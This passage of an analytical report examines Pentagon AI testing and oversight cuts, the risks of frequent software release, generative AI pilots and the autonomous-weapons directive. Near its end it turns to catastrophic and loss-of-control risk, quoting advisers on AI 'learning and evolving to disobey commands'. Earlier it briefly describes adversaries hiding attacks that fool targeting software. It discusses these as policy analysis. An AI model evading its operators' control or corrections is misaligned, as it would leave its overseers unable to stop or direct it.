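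Oversight is thinnest on the "middle tier of acquisition," a faster route for fielding new equipment that bypasses some of the traditional steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the Pentagon's operational testing office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Officers told GAO that the services might choose the route to avoid operational tests, but named no service that had done so. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require such oversight, since an office that Hegseth has told to drop its non-statutory functions has little reason to take on more.

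The public now has less information too. According to the Office of Senator Warren, all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The lawmakers asked why, and noted that as of May 2026 the Department had not supplied an analysis to justify the staff cuts.

### Testing what the Pentagon buys

GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Pentagon, for its April 2026 report on AI purchases, and officials at all five said they had trouble working out how to test AI before and after signing a contract. GAO also examined 13 acquisitions at four agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements. The four military acquisitions were Maven, an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for an Army combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure and test services. The report recorded difficulties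 rather than failures, and GAO warned that its sample doesn't represent all purchases.

Its civilian cases show the trade-off plainly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed software to help write disaster plans and couldn't meet its deadlines with a new contract. The agency used an existing contract instead, and as a result could not require the vendor to test the software after the award. On another project, agency officials expected a model that spots damaged buildings from the air to become less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images, as the truck detector did over snow. They didn't document what they had learned about the model's accuracy, so colleagues elsewhere may have to learn this for themselves.

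Maven's managers learned from their early experience. They now write performance requirements into follow-on contracts, and they have given several companies small contracts so that they can test products before committing to a larger purchase. This provides some of the evidence early and at low cost. But the Pentagon had no rule requiring officials to record such lessons, and the standard contract language for testing that the 2022 Responsible AI Pathway called for was still unfinished in September 2025.

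Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, found similar waste between the services. Test authorities increasingly ask for an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Each service decides how many samples and what kinds of attack the evidence must cover. If the Air Force has approved software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's case. Some new testing would be justified because ships differ from aircraft, but starting from scratch takes up the time of scarce testers. Congress has ordered a common assessment framework, due by June 2027.

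Courtney also points out that the test process does not require deliberate attacks on AI systems. Congress wants a policy on AI security, and the test office has its manual, but these are separate efforts. A targeting program could pass its operational assurance case and still mistake a painted school bus for an enemy vehicle, as Arnold and Toner imagined. He worked from policy documents and earlier research, without data from test programs, so his paper is better evidence of what the rules omit than of what testers do.

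### Was the test process itself the problem?

Hegseth's complaint that oversight slows the Pentagon down has support, some of it from GAO, the auditor that criticized his cuts. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to bring the Department's test policies closer to good industrial practice. It wanted testers to help plan purchases from the start, test in repeated rounds, and use "digital twins", computer models of equipment that are kept up to date with data from the real equipment. The Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

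The old sequence is flawed because testers who see a system only when it is nearly finished find its faults when repairs cost most, and the program manager has every reason to treat them as an obstacle. The sequence suits software even less. Officials on Project Linchpin told GAO that five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't reflect how AI works. By the end of such a program, the model would be several generations old. Test ranges may also be paying for unnecessary precautions, such as measures to protect a pilot when the aircraft is a small drone. CNAS recommended that the Department revise its safety policies for tests, because the risk to human lives is different when a vehicle has no crew.

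However, much of the delay in these accounts comes from offices other than the testing offices. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs complained to GAO about contracts that take two years to award. Most of the three to six months that Courtney contrasts with Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models is spent authorizing software on a network. Faster operational testing would not shorten either delay. The January 2026 board that can waive requirements might, but only case by case.

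The remedy that GAO proposed also requires testers. Suppose an AI project releases a version every two weeks, and each release takes one tester a week. That is 26 weeks of work a year, or half a tester. For the Department's 378 counted uses of AI, it comes to 189 people, not counting tests with real crews. Many of those uses are small and need far less testing, and automated tests would reduce the number further. Even so, the remedy spreads testers' work over the whole life of a project, and it is hard to see how fewer testers could do that for more software. By August 2026, the Department had reduced the old form of oversight but had not yet adopted the new one. It had carried out none of the 13 recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

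Courtney proposes matching the testing effort to the risk. Chatbots and other office software would pass an automated check within 72 hours. Software that supports missions, such as aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified it. Autonomous weapons and targeting would go through the full process. This is better than reviewing everything at the same speed, and it would free testers for the systems that justify waiting for 3,000 trials. But it can be hard to decide which category a system belongs in. Maven's software picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess, so its managers could describe it as an aid to intelligence analysis, while an officer who received its output during a battle would call it targeting.

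## Frequent release as a way to manage risk

In its 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense made frequent release its main answer to the conflict between speed and assurance. If testers can't establish before release that a system is safe, the Department can still learn about its faults from the people who use it. The Department promised to manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment", and claimed that each release cycle "will incrementally reduce risk". On this view, speed and assurance hardly conflict, because every release is also a test.

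### The cycle

The cycle begins with a minimum viable product. The Department of Defense gave the example of a user who asks for an advanced model to support decisions and first gets a simpler dashboard. In a hypothetical case, the dashboard shows a brigade how much fuel it has. Programmers give it to supply officers in a working unit, who soon notice that it counts fuel twice whenever a tanker truck is parked at a depot. The officers report this, and the programmers correct it and release a new version for them to try. After a few rounds, the programmers understand the brigade's records well enough to add forecasts. If they had started with the advanced model, they would have based its forecasts on the double-counted fuel.

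A long security review would break this cycle. Kane and Chaudhry write that authorizing software for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that reviewers assess a fixed configuration. If a team released a version every week, a 12-month review would cover one version while about 50 newer ones waited. The 2023 strategy therefore mentions "Continuous Authorization to Operate" as a policy for the Department to automate. Under this policy, an official approves how a team builds and monitors its software, and the team releases new versions under that approval unless the monitoring finds a serious problem.

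Congress has since written continuous authorization into law, but practice lags well behind. In a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, no decision-maker in the Department reported an authorization in under six months. The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that would do part of the paperwork, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on remarks by the Department's chief AI officer.

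Even if it worked perfectly, continuous authorization would cover only security, so the dashboard could count fuel twice for years and keep its authorization.

In its 2018 AI summary, the Department of Defense already wanted "rapid learning by failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". Failing early and on a small scale limits the harm, because few people depend on the tool yet and few are affected. In 2023, after listing practices such as experiments with minimum viable products, the Department wrote that "more is needed now, and at scale". It reserved wide adoption for tools that had passed rigorous testing. But under continuous deployment, programmers keep changing a tool after it passes, and each change can reach everyone who has it. A new fault can therefore appear late and affect many people.

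### The risks the Department had in mind

In context, both promises are narrower than they sound. The sentence about flawless forecasting begins with "These risks", which refers to the technical vulnerabilities that AI will introduce as it spreads. Frequent release is a good way to deal with many of these vulnerabilities, because a team that can release a version within a day can fix a security hole just as quickly.

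The claim that each release reduces risk comes from a passage about budgets, on a page headed "Risk Management". The Department of Defense was concerned that the technology would change too unpredictably for its resource planning. Short cycles help with this, since a team that discovers it is building the wrong thing has wasted weeks instead of years. The page also covers theft, privacy and bias, as well as "implementation risks" that the Department expected to reduce through coordination between components. The Department noted that the "warfighting use cases" for AI were expanding, but did not discuss what would happen if a fielded system failed in combat.

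Pentagon engineers already had a safety standard for that kind of harm, MIL-STD-882, which calls for "eliminating hazards, where possible", and for minimizing the risk from those that remain. It also sets thresholds for acceptable risk, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper critical of military AI adoption. Engineers who follow the standard have to forecast hazards before they hurt anyone, though nobody expects the forecasts to be flawless. The 2023 strategy did not cancel the standard, and other texts covered weapons. But the strategy did not specify when program managers should forecast hazards and when they should rely on the next release.

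### When another release makes a system safer

A release can add faults as well as remove them. Let *r* be the number of harmful failures per 1,000 uses, *s* the share of them that a release removes, and *a* the number that its new code adds. After the release the rate is *r* − *s* × *r* + *a*, so risk falls only if

*s* × *r* > *a*.

Suppose the fuel dashboard gives 20 wrong figures per 1,000 uses, and each release removes half of them and adds 1. The rate falls from 20 to 11, then to 6.5 and 4.25, and eventually settles near 2, where each release adds about as many errors as it removes. The Department's claim holds for this dashboard while it has many faults.

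Programmers can only correct faults they know about, so *s* is high when failures are frequent and users can see them. Supply officers, for example, can check the dashboard against the tanks. Because the method relies on letting failures happen, they also have to be reversible and do little harm. A wrong fuel figure may take only a phone call to resolve. Conditions also have to stay similar from one release to the next, or programmers will be correcting problems that no longer arise.

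Much of the Pentagon's office and maintenance software meets these conditions, but systems used in combat often don't. If a detector misses a truck and reports an empty road, nothing on the screen shows the error. After a strike, the attackers may never find out who was in the building. Somebody has to look for such errors, and KJZZ reported that some project officials told GAO they didn't know whether anyone would. Circumstances in combat also change. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI depends on many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable, so success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to performance in combat. The same is probably true of success in the Pentagon's own peacetime use.

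### Rare failures and patient enemies

Imagine an air-defense program that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 uses. Each release gets 1,000 uses before the next one replaces it. The probability that a release shows no such failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

About nine in ten releases therefore appear to have no fault, although they are no safer than the one that fails. On average, the programmers would first see the fault on the tenth release, and by then a crew may have fired at the aircraft.

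They would then have trouble telling whether their correction had worked. Say they give it a 50 percent chance. If it worked, the next release will certainly be free of the failure, and if it didn't, there is still a 90 percent chance of a clean release. After one clean release, the probability that the correction worked is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53.

A whole release cycle has raised their confidence from 50 to 53 percent. Ten clean releases would raise it to about 73 percent, if nothing else in the program changed.

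The program can even become more dangerous while its record looks good. Here *r* is 0.1 per 1,000 uses. If the programmers fully correct the fault whenever it appears, which happens in about one release in ten, *s* averages about 0.1 and each release removes 0.01 on average. New code that adds 0.02 would more than offset that reduction. Long trials of one fixed version could measure the danger, but frequent release leaves no time for them.

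An enemy can make failures even rarer in peacetime by holding back its attacks. If it discovers a paint pattern that hides its trucks from American software, it has good reason to save the pattern for a war, because using it in an exercise would show American programmers what to correct. Until then, the software's record gets longer and more reassuring but contains no information about the attack. Frequent release becomes valuable after the first attack, because a unit that can get a correction the next day is much better off than one that must wait a year for authorization.

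The first attack may still do great damage, because every copy of the software has the same flaw. Suppose that each of 200 drones has a 1 percent chance of breaking down on any given day, independently of the others. About two will break down on an average day, and the chance of losing more than ten at once is less than 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that the drones share a software flaw, with a 1 percent chance each day that something triggers it in all of them. The average is still two failures a day, but the whole fleet fails together about one day in 100. A commander could prepare for the first kind of failure by keeping a few spare drones.

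Programmers can reduce this danger by sending each new version to ten of the 200 drones before the rest. This catches faults that appear in ordinary use, but it does little against an enemy who waits to attack until all 200 have the new version.

### Generative AI as a test case

The Department soon had a chance to try its method on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Hicks announced Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023). The task force, part of the CDAO, was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the technology and speed up promising projects, but other bodies would make the policy. Hicks wanted its lessons to go to the Responsible AI Working Council.

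The CDAO set some limits later that year in interim guidance for internal use. A spokesperson described the main points in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The guidance did not ban public tools such as ChatGPT, but it allowed staff to enter only material already approved for public release. It prohibited them from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information such as health data. Components had to document the risks of each use and justify any risks they accepted. Staff remained accountable for their decisions, and the CDAO advised them to check everything the tools produced. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the task force, said experiments with public models were one reason not to restrict access to them.

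These limits fit the conditions for learning by release fairly well. The guidance prohibited inputs that could leak secrets, because a leak can't be undone. It let staff keep producing drafts and learning from them, because a bad first draft of a memo does little harm and can be corrected. The weak point was the advice to check every output, since checking takes some of the time the tool is supposed to save, and a busy officer may skip it.

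The CDAO's public *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reported that units trying generative AI were discovering problems as well as new uses. The models invented facts, could not explain their answers and had security weaknesses, and methods for testing them were limited. The CDAO nevertheless recommended continuing to "rapidly pilot" the technology, with test teams embedded in the pilots and provisional security authorizations for language models. It also wanted users to understand the limits of these tools before deploying them where safety or security was critical. The embedded test teams matter most for assurance because they could record officers' complaints for later teams to use.

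In December 2024, the CDAO closed the task force and started the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which would run pilots in the areas the task force had identified. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, the Department planned to spend $100 million on the first efforts, including $35 million for four pilots in 90-day increments. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, described the approach as "better brakes make faster trains". Her teams would test a tool and "rinse and repeat" until it was reliable enough to deploy, and she gave no deployment date because the timing would depend on the results. This was more cautious than the 2023 strategy, which had made deployment part of the repeated cycle.

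A year later, Hegseth opened GenAI.mil to all service members, civilian staff and contractors. In a memo that Lawfare published, he told them to make it part of their "daily workflows immediately". By September 2026, the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It had just added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its original Google model. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that both are cleared for controlled unclassified information, which the 2023 guidance had kept out of public tools.

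Use did reveal faults. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some users praised GenAI.mil for memos and award packages, while others worried about invented facts and about the stored web-search results it draws on. It is less clear whether such complaints lead to corrections. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) examined Donovan, another generative AI system, as a case study for the Army and found that such systems were poor at calculation and at reasoning about geography, and that procurement problems hindered improvement.

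The channel Hicks had chosen for the task force's lessons also failed for a time, because the Working Council stopped meeting around the time the task force closed.

### Has fielding outrun evaluation?

Kane and Chaudhry argued in August 2026, in the online magazine War on the Rocks, that the Pentagon now fields AI faster than it can evaluate it. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but both accept much of the case for speed. They call the removal of old barriers "long overdue", consider testing a system once and deploying it forever obsolete for models that change constantly, and want provisional security accreditation to become the default for those models. They object that security review and evaluation serve different purposes, and that the Pentagon lacks the people and methods for evaluation.

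Maven is Kane and Chaudhry's main example. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. During Operation Epic Fury, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct, though it is hard to see how outsiders could rule out a classified count. The 60 percent figure is also two years old and measures object recognition, which is several steps away from a decision to strike. Still, if no such count exists, the Pentagon has used the system intensively without learning how often it is wrong.

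Human reviewers can't supply the missing evidence if they have too little time to check the system's output. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it misidentified about 10 percent of them, which would be about 3,700 people, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Reviewers working that fast would rarely notice mistakes, so the developers would hear about few of them.

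The shortage of evaluators may be getting worse. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon went from one to eight authorized suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks, but it did not add evaluators to match, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It relies largely on performance tests that the suppliers provide. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three.

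Defenders of frequent release reply that use reveals faults that no laboratory finds. The Department of Defense had made much the same point in its 2018 AI summary. A laboratory can't easily reproduce a tired crew, a badly kept fuel record or an enemy who adapts. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) contrasts procurement aimed at compliance with procurement that relies on validation in battle, and argues that scarcity has pushed adversaries toward choices that make them more lethal than Western procurement allows. That supports learning from combat, but a more lethal weapon doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes about whom it attacks.

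The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which Kane and Chaudhry use as a warning, support both sides. The system had been tested for decades and its crews still trusted it when they shouldn't have, so defenders of frequent release are right that tests miss things. But the Army learned this from the deaths of three allied and American airmen, and testing is supposed to reveal such problems before anyone is killed.

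CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* compares AI to fighter jets, which no military would field without rigorous flight tests. Flight tests are also a way of learning by use, so the comparison doesn't show that defenders of frequent release are wrong to want experience. But a test pilot flies one aircraft while engineers record what it does, and the squadrons wait for the results.

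Kane and Chaudhry say their proposals would not slow the Pentagon's priority projects, so defenders who treat criticism of this kind as a call to slow down do not answer them. In September 2026, for example, the Pentagon's top AI official said of calls for a slowdown in AI development that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centers to compare each new version with human analysts on classified data, try to deceive it, and measure how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed. A model that has never been through such a comparison would stay out of targeting, however quickly it passed its security review. The latest public comparison they could find was the one from 2024.

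## Rules for autonomous weapons and the exception for urgent need

For weapons that choose their own targets, the Department already has roughly the kind of barrier that Kane and Chaudhry want. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. In the flowchart in the 2023 version, a refusal leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The ethical principles and the Responsible AI tasks gave nobody a comparable power to block a system.

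Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. As the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, its purpose was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, and the 2023 version has the same purpose. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders.

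The directive's glossary gives "minimize" a weaker meaning than usual, which is to reduce risk "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than to avoid all risk by never attacking. The rule therefore includes both sides of the earlier comparison, the expected harm from failure (*d* × *L*) and the value of having the weapon (*V*). The directive gives no figure for an acceptable risk, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for ensuring that "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" are set.

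The other standard requires a weapon's design to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A ship's crew facing 20 missiles in a minute can't make 20 separate decisions, but the captain can decide when to switch on the defenses and what they may fire at. A drone that searches a town for hours gives people more time to decide, so reviewers could reasonably require more human judgment. This flexibility is useful, but two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. In June 2026, a Pentagon official went further than the directive by saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

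### Which weapons need approval

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, singly or as a specific group. A drone that an officer sends after one particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, but a drone she sends to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the Department of Defense does not count a type of target as a specific group.

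Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt. The first is supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire only at equipment. The second is supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, again provided that they fire only at equipment. The third is weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

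The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because these systems have a narrow task and only seconds to perform it. But a Patriot battery protecting troops from missiles would probably qualify, and Patriots shot down one allied and one American aircraft in 2003. An exempt weapon still has to pass its tests and a legal review. Commanders also need the senior officials' approval before they use a weapon approved for defending a ship to hunt boats along a coast.

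The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, unarmed drones and cyber capabilities. According to DefenseScoop (2023), Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that other policies already govern cyber systems and that the Department saw no need to add them to the directive. These reviewers would therefore never examine the network-breaking program in Scharre's example of a race.

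Software that only recommends targets is also hard to classify. The directive covers "cuing potential targets to operators" when a weapon system does it, but excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven's managers could argue that Maven is not a weapon, although its output may determine what a weapon hits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

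### The two reviews

The first review comes before formal development, which for most programs begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design. The reviewers are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. All three officials must agree at each review. A working group advises them, and it includes lawyers and members from the test office, the CDAO and the Joint Staff.

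| | To show before development | To show before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgment** | The design allows for it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| **Limits on an attack** | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks its operator | No separate item |
| **Bystanders** | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
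| **Failures** | The design minimizes them | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly |
| **Operators** | No separate item | They have training and understand the controls, including how to switch functions off |
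| **AI** | Plans exist to follow the ethical principles and the Pathway | Its use will be consistent with both |
| **Law** | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The first review mostly concerns designs and plans, and the second mostly evidence. Having both is sensible because a bad idea costs less to stop before the weapon is built, but nobody can know how the weapon behaves until it exists. The directive also requires tests to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a larger *L* calls for more proof. The 2018 and 2023 strategies contain no such rule.

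The military service or agency that wants the weapon submits it for review, so it is also the first to judge whether a review is necessary. It can ask the working group for advice but doesn't have to. The directive calls for Pentagon purchasing rules that require officials to document any claim to an exemption. A later inspector could then see who decided that a weapon was only semi-autonomous, and why.

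### Testing and retesting

The testing rules apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and whether or not the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the program, so they cover weapons on the middle tier of acquisition, where the Director oversees few programs. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification, validation, developmental tests and realistic operational tests. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and test the weapon against an enemy who adapts. These requirements go further than the general test process, which Courtney found does not require deliberate attacks on AI.

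After the initial operational test, programmers can change the software, but testers must check that the change has not degraded "critical safety features" and look for new "operating states". The Director can order more tests of each new state. If the change alters the "state transition matrix", a table of which states can follow which, the Director may also require a new operational test of the whole system.

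Suppose a drone searches for vehicles, tracks one, and attacks it only if its operator approves. The last column of the table shows what happens after an update that lets the drone attack without approval when an enemy jams its radio.

| From | To | Original software | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Tracking | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking | Asking the operator | Yes | Yes |
| Asking the operator | Attacking | Yes, if the operator agrees | Yes, if the operator agrees |
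| Tracking | Attacking | No | Yes, if the radio is jammed |

The new path could trigger a test of the whole system. It also makes a semi-autonomous drone autonomous, so the service would need senior approval before developing the update and again before fielding it.

Now suppose that the programmers only retrain the drone to recognize trucks in snow. The matrix stays the same, but the drone may start to mistake buses for trucks. A check of its safety features, such as the command that calls off an attack, could miss this. The Department of Defense also requires the service to monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing. If a weapon already has senior approval, the service must seek a new approval when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. But without running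 the tests, it is hard to judge whether retraining made a substantial difference.

The directive incorporates the idea of frequent release by requiring quick reprogramming. Before fielding a weapon, engineers must show that they can correct unintended behavior in time. But this ability is an extra safeguard on a weapon that has already passed its tests, and the correction must also be tested.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

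The 2012 text already required weapons to "function as anticipated", and the 2023 text barely changed the definition of an autonomous weapon. It replaced intervention by "a human operator" with intervention by "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

The main additions concern AI. Weapons with AI must now follow the ethical principles and the Responsible AI Pathway, and the CDAO has to help turn both into "concrete, testable requirements". Services must also design the AI to withstand real-world conditions, attacks and spoofing. This restores a robustness requirement for weapons, which the Department had dropped from its "reliable" principle in 2020. The testing rule is less demanding, since testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". A drone could therefore pass without being tested in snow if its requirements didn't mention snow.

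The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Much of the added length is explanation, including the flowchart, and material on the new working group. The revision imposed no major new limits on developers of robotic weapons, and the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense considered the clarifications helpful to them.

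### The waiver

The exception for urgent need, a single sentence, allows any of the four officials who take part in the reviews to ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the requirements "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver can cover both senior approvals and every item the reviewers would have checked.

A waiver removes only the review in which senior officials check that the directive's other requirements have been met. The weapon must still allow for appropriate human judgment and go through its tests, lawyers must still review it, and operators must still be trained. This exception is much narrower than permission to skip testing, but a service in a hurry would be judging its own evidence, at least for weapons that the test office does not oversee.

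The earlier numbers show when a waiver might be worthwhile. In wartime, fielding the system a year sooner had a value of 40, so three months are worth 10. For a weapon with an *L* of 2,000, a three-month review pays for itself if it lowers the probability of failure by more than

10 / 2,000 = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

With an untried weapon, a good reviewer could easily prevent enough harm to justify the delay, but probably not with a small variation on a familiar one. A waiver is easier to justify for the variation, or when a week's delay would lead to many deaths. The directive doesn't require the Deputy Secretary to weigh the benefit of a review against the harm of delay. It also doesn't define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver, or require the officials to complete the review later.

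Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could potentially go further and waive the testing rules that the directive's own waiver leaves in force.

### Replicator

In August 2023, seven months after Hicks approved the revised directive, the Department put it under pressure by announcing Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. That set the deadline between February and August 2025.

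Officials gave the public little information to check whether autonomous weapons followed the directive. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive ensures the Department can field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law", but would not discuss the review of "any particular weapon system". Outsiders also could not tell whether anyone had asked Hicks, who could waive the review as Deputy Secretary, to do so for a Replicator weapon.

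Replicator could have complied with the directive without much delay. The directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones, and thousands of munitions could be fielded without senior review if operators picked the targets. A swarm that kept looking for targets after losing contact with its operators would need that review.

For the same reason, a count of deliveries would be a poor measure of the directive's effect. Production problems, a lack of money or immature technology could cause a shortfall, and a full delivery could consist entirely of systems that needed no senior review.

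### How much the review has been used

The secrecy began before Replicator. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Department was serious about having policies for autonomous weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review. Human Rights Watch also reported that a Pentagon official, asked about this at a January 2023 briefing, declined to comment on individual weapons.

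A review with no known cases may have worked well, if services dropped doubtful ideas before submitting them. It may also have been unnecessary, if nobody proposed a weapon that required it. Or services may have kept an operator's approval in the design, at least on paper, to avoid the review. The public can't tell these explanations apart, which is a good argument for publishing at least the number of reviews, refusals and waivers. An enemy would learn very little about any one weapon from those totals.

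Defenders can fairly reply that the Department did not have to create this barrier. It pointed out in 2023 that every weapon already goes through extensive testing and that the directive "requires something more" for autonomous weapons that are not exempt. Human Rights Watch and the Department also disagree about what the directive is for. The Department wants autonomous weapons that work as commanders intend, while many critics want to prohibit some of them even if they work, so better testing can't settle the disagreement.

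### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. No new version appears to have been published by early December, although the Department may have completed one that remains unreleased. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and it is uncertain how long its details will last.

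The memorandum could make the updated rules either looser or stricter. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could treat the senior reviews as such barriers. It also requires AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". If the Department adopted that definition, the drone would have to perform in snow even if its requirements didn't mention snow.

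The order came during a dispute over who may limit such weapons. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful, and the company sued after the government took action against it, according to the Associated Press in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If companies can't set such limits, the directive's reviews become more important. Congress may also add rules of its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved rules on autonomous weapons.

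Hegseth has shortened approvals for counter-drone weapons, many of which probably qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions. In a memorandum of 28 September, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and set a 10-day target for legal reviews. The memorandum also allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is more careful than a general order to hurry, because interim approvals still require test results. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

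Two days after signing that memorandum, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Under the 2023 directive, competitions and exercises can supply evidence before the second review because they don't count as fielding. Combat does count as fielding, so a new weapon that selects its own targets would need its approvals, an exemption or a waiver before its performance in combat could be used as evidence.

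## Whether catastrophic and loss-of-control risks appear

The weapons directive is meant to keep machines from attacking the wrong people or things. Worse outcomes are possible. A machine's mistake could lead to a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties, nuclear escalation or worse. People could also lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer correct, stop or direct it.

The Pentagon's texts from 2018 to 2023 mention catastrophe mainly in connection with nuclear war. Loss of control in this sense appears in a 2019 footnote by outside advisers. Neither AI strategy discusses it, and the weapons directive uses "loss of control" to mean something else. The table gives the closest passage from each text.

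| Document | Nearest words | What they refer to | What action follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons directive, 2012 version | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | Intruders who take over a weapon | Protection against tampering and hacking |
| AI Strategy summary, 2018 | "near- and long-term AI safety"; "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents" | Unreliable AI, and misunderstandings between countries | Research and dialogue; nothing specific to the long term |
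| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 (advice only) | "learning and evolving to disobey commands" | Loss of control | A proposed principle, which the Department then shortened |
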